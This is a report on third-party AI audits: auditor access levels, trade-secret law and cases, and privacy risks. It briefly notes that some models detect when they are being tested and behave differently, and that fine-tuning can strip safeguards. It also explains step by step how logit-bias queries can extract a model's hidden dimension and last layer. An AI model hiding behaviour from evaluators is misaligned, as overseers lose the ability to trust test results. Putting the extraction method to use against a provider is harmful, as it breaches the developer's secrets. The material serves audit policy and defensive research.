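# Trade secret, privacy and security risks of third-party AI audits, and security standards for auditors

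## What an AI auditor does and what the auditor gets to see

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it (the developer), by an independent organisation (the auditor). Many auditors prefer to call themselves evaluators or assessors. Auditors test what a model can do, try to get past its safeguards, and compare the developer's safety claims with its records. They can do only part of this from outside, so a developer may also give them versions of a model that the public never sees, descriptions of how it trained the model, or lists of weaknesses it has yet to fix. Competitors, criminals and hostile states could all use this material, and each auditor that holds some of it is another place it could leak from. The size of that risk depends first on what auditors receive.

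### Audits, inspections and disclosure duties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an AI audit. It covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems perform no more than a year behind the best available. An auditor verifies such a company's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". According to the paper, nobody was yet doing this in full at the end of 2025. Most work called auditing is narrower and examines one model at a time. In this narrower work, an outside organisation assesses a model's capabilities, safety properties or security, as described in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI),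 a British security think tank.

Definitions of a "third-party" auditor vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as journalists, and calls hired ones "external". This distinction is hard to apply in AI, where auditors usually work under a private agreement with the developer but are only sometimes paid by it. Here, "third-party" covers both kinds of auditor.

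Three related activities are easy to confuse with an audit. The first is internal testing, which still makes up much of the safety work on AI models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company's own staff do this testing, so no outsider receives anything that could leak.

Regulators have legal power to inspect a developer, while auditors usually need the developer's consent. Under the European Union's data protection law, for example, national authorities have broad powers to test for compliance. Government testing institutes fall somewhere between regulators and auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies, but CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. This report treats both as auditors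 when tracing who holds sensitive material.

A public disclosure duty requires a company to publish information or file it with an agency, and need not involve an independent examiner. New York City's Local Law 144 requires both disclosure and an audit. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the result.

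Sensitive material can leave a developer by two routes. On the confidential route, the developer gives material to an auditor under an agreement, and secrecy depends on how well the auditor protects it. On the disclosure route, a rule requires the developer to publish or file material. The wording of the rule determines what must be released, and publication cannot be undone. Legislators have tried to protect secrets on both routes. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires some businesses to submit regular risk assessments but, as Cen and Alur note, it specifies that they need not divulge trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, with confidentiality and professional secrecy in those audits.

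In a single audit, a company can share evidence with the auditor in confidence, and the auditor can publish its conclusions in a report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for using outside evaluators. It says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

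### Three depths of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for companies that build large models, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it through three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), each of which combines access to the model, information about the model, and time to work.

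An auditor might want to know whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. At AL1, the lowest access level, the auditor has black-box access with minimal information. They send requests and read the model's answers, along with its "chain of thought", the written working it produces before answering. They can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous questions and answers. They also learn how those filters work.

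AL2 adds grey-box access. The auditor can fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples the auditor chooses, to check for hacking skills that ordinary questioning missed. The auditor can also read log-probabilities, the scores that show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. With these scores, the auditor can estimate, without asking the same question thousands of times, how often a dangerous answer would appear. The developer also explains its own test methods in detail.

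At AL3 the auditor has white-box access to the activations (the numbers passing through the model as it works), the gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result), and the filters, which can be tested separately. The auditor also gets comprehensive information, including a breakdown of the training data, full transcripts of the developer's internal tests, and the collections of hostile prompts the developer uses to train refusals. In the cyberattack case, the auditor could check the developer's own hacking tests line by line. Charnock and colleagues set at least 20 business days for the two lower levels and a longer period for AL3.

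Hurel and colleagues adopt these levels and sort the material by kind. Their paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They use the classification to rate security risks, but the table below lists only what an auditor would see.

| Type of access | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Final answers, patterns of refusal | Raw chain of thought, scores for possible next words | Raw activations and outputs |
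| Model internals, reading | None listed | Selected activations, some details of architecture | All weights, architecture and internal states |
| Model internals, changing | None listed | Fine-tuning | Full power to alter the model |
| Configuration | Basic documentation, if the developer supplies it | System prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | All settings, including those used in deployment |
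| Training and evaluation data | Minimal documentation | Descriptions of the data, evaluation results | Full training data, threat models |
| Surrounding tools and software | Model name, basic connection, input and output filters | Code execution, authentication tokens | Full infrastructure access, network configuration |
| Computing infrastructure | None listed | Server configuration | Hardware and network specifications |

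Charnock and colleagues place the chain of thought and the system prompt at AL1, but Hurel and colleagues place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2. A reader who sees "AL1 access" in an audit report therefore can't be sure whether the auditor saw the model's reasoning. The ambiguity at the top level, AL3, is more serious. Hurel and colleagues include reading the weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who can copy the weights and has the means to run them has the model. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor can do much white-box work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Two auditors could therefore both claim white-box access even though the risk of model theft differs greatly between them.

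### Why outputs are not enough

The standard argument for deeper access dates from early 2024, when outside audits of leading closed models were, as far as the public knew, almost entirely black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues first that testers can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so they may miss the most serious failures, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. With gradients, an attack algorithm can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of the time, came from running such an algorithm on an openly available model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one.

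They also pointed out that querying a model can show that a fault exists, but no finite number of good answers can show that it doesn't. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Black-box tests could only produce replies that seem even-handed. If a classifier reading the model's internal states could not tell whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model has no such bias.

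Another argument for letting auditors fine-tune a model is that safety training can hide abilities without removing them. Researchers found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo nearly all of a model's safeguards. An auditor who cannot fine-tune the model will miss what it might do if a thief, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, removed those safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, data, methods and internal test results. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can spend time testing other things.

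Nobody has published a measurement of how much deeper access would improve audits of commercial models. The case for it rests on research with open models and on sound but limited reasoning. The evidence was strongest for image models. Gradient attacks are harder on text, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones and that tools for reading a model's internals remain imperfect. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

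In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an auditor that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem arose well before outsiders usually receive a model, so no test of the finished version could have caught it. Apollo adds that risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as its model, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo was itself preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside a developer for a sustained period. It therefore had an interest in the paper's conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

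### The argument for restraint

Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs, at minimum, to be able to query the trained model as a black box. They compare four things a developer might show: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained "skeleton" of the model, and the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models, depending on other choices in training, so none of the three can establish how a particular system behaves. Only tests of the trained model produce evidence about that system, and black-box querying is the weakest access that allows them.

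It also has practical advantages. The auditor sees no proprietary code or private data, the same test works on systems with different designs, and auditors can repeat it cheaply. Each further level of access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which could take away the company's competitive advantage or help bad actors find weaknesses. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property.

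They do not claim that black-box access is always sufficient. It reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking formula around 2017 gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of a "like". The company found only in 2019 that this had amplified misinformation and other low-quality posts, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula might have asked the company to justify the weighting.

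One proposal for deciding how much more access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a statistical test. The parties first agree on what to presume, for example that the system complies with the law, and how often the audit may wrongly conclude otherwise. They then calculate how much evidence the auditor needs and what access is required to get it. This works better for a hiring tool with a legal standard for bias than for a frontier model, where nobody can yet specify every failure worth looking for.

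Both sides accept black-box access as a minimum, but they disagree about who has to justify going further. Cen and Alur would require the auditor to show a need for more access, while Casper and colleagues hold that greater scrutiny calls for greater access. One premise of Cen and Alur's position has weakened since 2024. They wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice, because software, unlike a hiring manager, does not misreport its preferences to an examiner. That no longer holds for a model that can detect a test and behave differently during it.

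### How the need for information grows with the assurance sought

Brundage and colleagues link the access an auditor gets to how much confidence readers want to place in the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far others can rely on an audit's conclusion. Charnock's similarly abbreviated access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what the auditor receives.

At AAL-1, which provides limited assurance, an auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on one system. The auditor queries several versions of the system, reads its chains of thought, and can turn off its safety filters. The auditor also gets an overview of safeguards, an organisation chart, and written statements about training, which it takes largely on trust. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.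 The authors count among the first audits at this level a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and uses records in place of many of those statements. The auditor gets grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training and testing logs, accounts of how the company allocated its computing power, part of the training data, and information about past incidents. It also interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests. This can expose negligence or selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes nobody is actively deceiving it.

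An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit runs for years. The auditor gets white-box access to every model, along with the training data and an ongoing view of internal communications about safety, and may examine any system or decision. At AAL-4 (very high assurance), several independent teams inspect weights, logs and deployment settings, and visit sites at short notice, to catch a company that is trying to cheat. AAL-4 is meant for uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

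They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Many of them work for organisations that conduct or promote audits, including METR, Apollo and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which may help explain their ambition for the field.

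Auditors at higher assurance levels must rule out deception by the developer, so they need the original material rather than a summary. More people also hold that material, since AAL-3 calls for several auditors with specialist subcontractors and AAL-4 calls for separate teams. The audits that would most reassure a sceptical public would therefore also create the most places where information could leak.

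### Who audits now, and what they get

The field is small. METR, Apollo and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, are among its best-known private organisations. AISI, a government body, assessed 30 models in its first two years. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few received early or privileged access, which was usually black-box. Confidential contracts set the terms of access. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

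Government auditors have received more access than the nonprofit METR. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and documented vulnerabilities. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

In September 2026 the leading companies promised evaluators much deeper access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match him. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. On 18 September more than 100 signatories endorsed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions,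 developers would not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Each developer would also admit several evaluators with different expertise, which would strengthen the audit but let more people learn the developer's secrets.

Anthropic moved first, on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company withholds customer data, exchanges with its lawyers, and the architecture of its models. It fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, though it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when there is a real need. METR has separated the team even from METR researchers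 who work with Anthropic on other projects. The worry about shared evaluators will be hard to remove. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw income from many sources so that no single client can pressure them, but an auditor with many clients could carry secrets from one to another.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff it calls "embedded assessors". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme falls short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can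 read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Anthropic lets auditors move around much as staff do but withholds certain kinds of content from them. OpenAI instead restricts whom its assessors may talk to and what they may overhear, which protects more secrets but prevents the unplanned conversations in which, as Von Arx put it, employees "help you find your blind spots".

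## Trade secrets and how an audit can expose them

If the architectural details that Anthropic withholds from METR reached a rival, Anthropic's legal remedy would depend largely on whether a court considered them a trade secret. Trade secrets, unlike patents, require no registration. A company owns one for as long as the information meets a legal test, and loses it when the information becomes public.

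### The legal tests in the United States and Europe

The US definition of a trade secret, amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). It covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, methods and code, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

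The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), has a very similar test. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Under both laws, whether information is secret depends on what people in the field know. Nobody can claim the transformer, the standard design for language models, as a secret, because AI developers can describe it even though most members of the public could not.

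The laws differ slightly on what makes information valuable. The US test depends on whether someone else could profit from the information. The directive's preamble is broader and counts information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's finances, strategic position or ability to compete. An embarrassing test result might therefore qualify as a trade secret more easily in Europe.

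Neither test depends on how dangerous the information is. A short prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could be very harmful if misused but have little commercial value, while a customer list can be a trade secret with no bearing on safety. A developer that calls something "sensitive" may therefore mean that it would help rivals, attackers, or both.

### Which audit materials qualify

The table below applies the two tests to what an auditor might see. Most entries are based on a reading of the statutes, since only datasets have come before a judge in the AI cases discussed here.

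| Material | Is it a trade secret? | Main weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Plainly yes | None, unless the developer releases them |
| Detailed, unpublished training recipe | Plainly yes | Rivals may use or publish the same methods |
| Data mixture | Probably, if it is distinctive | Many of the sources are public |
| Architecture | Unusual details yes, general design no | Outsiders can measure some features |
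| Internal test results | Depends on the result | A single score may be worth little to a rival |
| Compute figures | Doubtful for totals, stronger for detailed allocations | A total reveals little about method |

A model's weights are the clearest example of a trade secret because they are expensive to produce, the developer keeps them on its own servers, and a rival with the means to run them could offer the same product. The training recipe, meaning the order of training stages, the settings and the methods that worked, is almost as clear an example. Leading developers try to keep this kind of information private. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method from its report on the model. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons.

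A data mixture is the combination of sources, such as web pages, books and code, on which a developer trains a model. Any competitor can download many of these sources. However, the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, states that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret even if every part of it is generally known. A developer's selection and weighting of public data could therefore be a trade secret even if the developer owns none of the data.

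Compute figures are harder to defend as trade secrets. Knowing how much computing power went into a model might help a rival judge how far behind it is, but wouldn't show it how to catch up. A breakdown of spending by training stage would be more useful to a rival, because it would show which stages the developer thought were worth the money.

Internal test results vary most in how much they would help a rival. From a large set of detailed results, a rival could learn which approaches fail and avoid the cost of trying them, but it would save very little by learning only that a model failed 12% of a certain kind of test. Companies have nonetheless won protection for safety data, most importantly in a dispute about pesticides.

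### Confidential disclosure and publication

A developer that shows a trade secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement normally keeps its rights in the secret, because the auditor has a duty not to disclose or misuse it. Breaking that duty is unlawful under US and EU law. A rival that buys the information from the auditor is also liable if it knew, or should have known, that the auditor was breaching its duty. Under the EU directive, an auditor may lawfully learn trade secrets during an audit required by law, but any legal duty of confidentiality still applies.

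The agreement also helps to show that the developer took reasonable measures, though how much it helps probably depends on the auditor. Neither law specifies a level of security, but a developer that sent its weights to an organisation it knew had poor security might struggle to show that its measures were reasonable, whatever the contract required.

A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is published. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that an owner who reveals a secret to the public, or to people with no duty of confidentiality, loses the property right in it. If an auditor publishes a secret without permission, the developer can sue the auditor for the loss, but competitors who have read it will still know it. Under the EU directive, courts should not even bar a company from using a former secret if the company was not at fault for its becoming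 public.

The *Monsanto* case concerned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which decides whether companies may sell a pesticide in the United States. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data supporting its applications. A 1978 law let the EPA use such data when considering other companies' applications and disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

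The Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law was silent about what the EPA could do with the data. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that they would stay secret.
- From then until 30 September 1978, a company could label data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from publishing them if it agreed with the label. Publishing those data later could be a taking.
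- From 1 October 1978, the law told applicants that the EPA could disclose safety data. A company that applied anyway had accepted the condition in return for the right to sell its product.

The Supreme Court held that, even for the middle period, the lower court should not have blocked the EPA from acting, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The Court also refused to treat a general law against leaks by federal employees as a promise of confidentiality.

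A developer that gives material to a government auditor such as CAISI has a much stronger claim if it first obtains an express written promise of confidentiality than if it only expects officials to be discreet. The constitutional rule does not apply to private auditors, but a developer that uses one also depends on the promise it obtained before handing over the material.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

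California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raises the same problem for AI. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to publish a summary of the training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. The law does not require developers to publish weights, architecture or the datasets themselves.

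Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data law. xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed the datasets' sources, sizes and cleaning methods as trade secrets, and argued that forced publication would be a taking without compensation and that the law violates its right to free speech. As an example of the harm, xAI said in a passage quoted by SoylentNews that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI was not, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

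On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract, because the company had described why datasets matter to AI developers in general without showing what was distinctive about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their training data summaries without going to court. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to.

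That ruling was still the latest on 28 November 2026. The Ninth Circuit had heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision. The duty to publish remains in force, and Bernal has paused the underlying case until the appeal is over. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest, however, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

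The judge's complaint about abstraction is fair. xAI's hypothetical is plausible for a rare dataset that a rival could buy, but much weaker for "public internet data", xAI's own description of part of its training material. The law is also unclear about how much detail a "high-level" summary needs, which is a harder problem. A summary that named every supplier might well reveal something valuable.

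Both sides can draw on *Monsanto*. A developer that releases a new model in California today knows that it must publish a summary, much as Monsanto knew the conditions after 1978, but a developer that trained and released a model in 2022 did not know this. California could reply that it had never promised such developers secrecy. But Monsanto chose to give its data to the EPA in return for permission to sell, whereas xAI had given California nothing when the law was passed.

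A developer that resists an auditor's request on trade-secret grounds could reasonably be held to Bernal's standard too. It would have to identify the particular item, say how it differs from what rivals already do, and explain how the loss would occur.

### What a confidentiality agreement can reach

A developer could lose its advantage through an audit if someone steals the model, reconstructs its capabilities, or takes what they learned to their next job. A confidentiality agreement protects much better against some of these than others.

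**Model theft** means copying a model's weights without permission. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the auditor's staff from doing this and require the auditor to protect any copy it holds, but it cannot bind a hacker who breaks into the auditor's systems. Trade-secret law in the United States and the EU does cover the hacker, though a lawsuit is of little use against a hostile state or a thief nobody can identify. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on security, or on keeping the weights on its own servers.

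**Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about how a developer made a model to build a similar one. Suppose an auditor reads that a developer tried five ways of training a model to use software and that only the fourth worked. A rival who learned this could skip the four that failed. The agreement can forbid the auditor from using or passing on what it read, but it can't stop a rival from discovering the fourth method independently, which both laws allow.

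Both laws also generally allow people to learn a secret by studying or testing a product they have obtained lawfully. In Europe, though, a contract can forbid this, so a developer can have an auditor agree not to use test access to work out the model's design. A rival with an ordinary customer account may be free to try, unless the terms of service forbid it. A rival can also distill the model without an auditor, by training its own model on the answers it receives as a customer.

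**Carried knowledge** is what auditors remember when they move to another employer or client. According to the Ninth Circuit instruction, a fact can remain a trade secret even if an employee has only memorised it, but an employee's personal skills and talents cannot be a trade secret. The EU directive likewise protects employees' freedom to use experience and skills they gained honestly in the normal course of their work.

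An agreement can forbid an evaluator from disclosing a specific fact, such as that 40% of a developer's training data was synthetic. But the evaluator may also have become much better at noticing when a model is hiding its reasoning, and the next client is entitled to benefit from that skill. Much useful knowledge falls between facts and skills. For example, an evaluator who has seen several developers' failures may have a good sense of which ideas are worth trying, and could use it without consciously revealing anything.

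Misuse of a trade secret is also hard to prove. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. Even after rewriting its complaint once, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A developer that suspected an auditor of helping a rival with a few words of advice would face the same difficulty. Keeping an audit team away from other clients' work avoids the need to prove what an auditor remembered.

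### How a model's scores reveal its size

A model's answers can leak a trade secret even if no one discloses a document. The clearest published example concerns a language model's hidden dimension, or width, which is the length of the list of numbers the model produces just before choosing its next word. The width often indicates how large the whole model is.

To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), the model scores every token in its vocabulary. It calculates the scores by multiplying a fixed matrix, learned in training, by the hidden vector, a list of numbers it computes from the prompt. The matrix has one row for each token.

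Take a toy model with four words and a hidden dimension of two:

| Word | Row of the fixed matrix | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score for "bird" under prompt B, for example, is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5.

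An outsider sees only the scores, a list of four numbers for each prompt. The lists for A and B are independent because neither is a multiple of the other. The list for C equals twice the list for A plus the list for B, so it adds nothing new. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the lists for A and B, because every hidden vector has only two numbers. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore two, which is the hidden dimension. The outsider has learned it without seeing the matrix or any hidden vector.

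Let W be the matrix, with l rows (one per token) and h columns, where h is the hidden dimension, and let H be the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors for n prompts. The scores are then Q = WH, and the rank of Q cannot exceed h. It equals h if W has h independent columns and the prompts produce h independent hidden vectors, which Carlini and colleagues found to hold for the larger models they checked. The method works only if l is larger than h, which is easily true in practice. The open LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

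Computers round numbers, so a later list is never an exact combination of earlier ones. The researchers therefore used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The true directions give large values and rounding errors give tiny ones, so the number of values before the sharp drop is the hidden dimension.

The same calculation recovers most of the information in the matrix, but not its exact numbers. In the toy model, doubling the first number in every row and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the scores unchanged, so nobody could tell from the scores which version was real.

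### The attack on OpenAI's models

Companies did not show users their commercial models' raw scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a "bias" to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features.

Suppose the toy model showed only its two most likely words, which for prompt A would be "fish" and "dog". An attacker can bring "bird" to the top by adding 10 to its score. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the gap between two words does not change. The attacker sees "bird" 7 points above "fish", subtracts the added 10, and learns that "bird" really scores 3 points below "fish". With five tokens visible, the researchers could use one as a fixed reference and measure four others in each query until they had the complete list of scores.

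The researchers first tested the rank calculation on six open models. For five of them, the result was within one of the true hidden dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the result was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions. The researchers then got OpenAI's permission to test five of its commercial models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension found | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the whole last layer |
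|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage, with very small errors after allowing for the ambiguity described above, and then deleted the data. They published the dimensions of the three older models, which OpenAI had retired, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request.

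OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not specify their exact changes, but it discusses several options, including removing the bias feature, adding noise to the scores, and stopping users from combining bias with log-probabilities. The last option would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not stop it, because the researchers also found a way to recover scores without log-probabilities, using about 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

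The attack breached secrecy but recovered only one layer, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it. Each earlier layer involves calculations that cannot be undone in this way. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that this limit comes from what a model's outputs can reveal, so a cleverer version of the same attack would not overcome it.

The results make it uncertain whether a model's hidden dimension is legally a trade secret. A developer would struggle to argue that rivals could not "readily" discover a number that cost $1 to measure, at least if the terms of service allowed them to measure it. Once the provider blocks the method, the number may become hard to discover again. Whether an architectural detail counts as a secret can therefore depend on how the developer designs its public interface.

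An auditor with enough log-probabilities from a model might be able to calculate its width, even if the developer had withheld every document about its architecture. Charnock and colleagues would give auditors log-probabilities at their middle access level. A careful agreement would therefore cover what the auditor infers as well as what the developer hands over.

### When the secret is also evidence about safety

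A model's hidden dimension has little to do with whether the model is dangerous. How a developer trained a safeguard is a harder case. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. It pays experts to write thousands of hostile prompts, all in English, trains the filter on them, and keeps both the prompts and the method private.

This information would probably be a trade secret under both laws. It cost money to produce, and a rival could use it to build a similar filter for less. An auditor also needs it, since an auditor who learned that every prompt was in English would immediately test the filter in other languages.

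The information can be a trade secret even if the filter is important to safety. But that is a weak reason to withhold it from the auditor, because disclosure under a confidentiality agreement leaves the developer's rights intact. The developer has a better argument if it points to a practical risk, such as the auditor's computers being insecure or the same staff soon advising a competitor. Those problems can be fixed without withholding the information.

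Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the information. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* offers one possible compromise. It generally allowed the EPA to disclose health and safety data but protected manufacturing processes, unless disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury. For the filter, this would mean publishing its failure rate in each language while keeping the training prompts private. The lower court had thought the EPA's approval of a product gave the public all the assurance it needed, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much evidence the public should see. In a voluntary AI audit, the parties decide this in their contract unless some other law applies.

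The compromise works less well for AI safeguards than for pesticides. Telling farmers that a chemical is toxic helps them avoid harm, but announcing that a filter fails in a particular language also tells attackers which language to use. That security risk may justify delaying publication until the developer has fixed the filter, even if the information has no commercial value. The risk largely disappears after the fix, while a trade-secret claim over the prompts could last for years.

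The EU directive protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest. An auditor who discovered that a filter had been trained only in English could not safely rely on this protection, since a poor safeguard is not necessarily misconduct. The auditor's position would be stronger if the developer had told customers that the filter worked in every language when its own tests showed it did not.

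## Personal data that audits can expose

Sharing personal data with an auditor can put people at risk who have no part in the audit agreement, whereas sharing a training recipe puts the developer's own property at risk. For example, a leak might harm someone whose phone number appeared on a web page that the developer copied years ago.

### Whose data an audit can touch

| People | How an audit reaches their data | What a leak could reveal |
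|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | The auditor gets the model to repeat training text, or reads the dataset | Contact details, old posts, private documents that reached the web |
| Users | The auditor reads a sample of conversations to see how the model behaves in real use | Medical, financial or legal problems they described to a chatbot |
| People in a bias test | The auditor links each decision to a person's sex, ethnicity or health | The traits on which others might discriminate against them |
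| Employees | The auditor interviews them or reads internal messages | Criticism of their employer, or personal matters such as sick leave |

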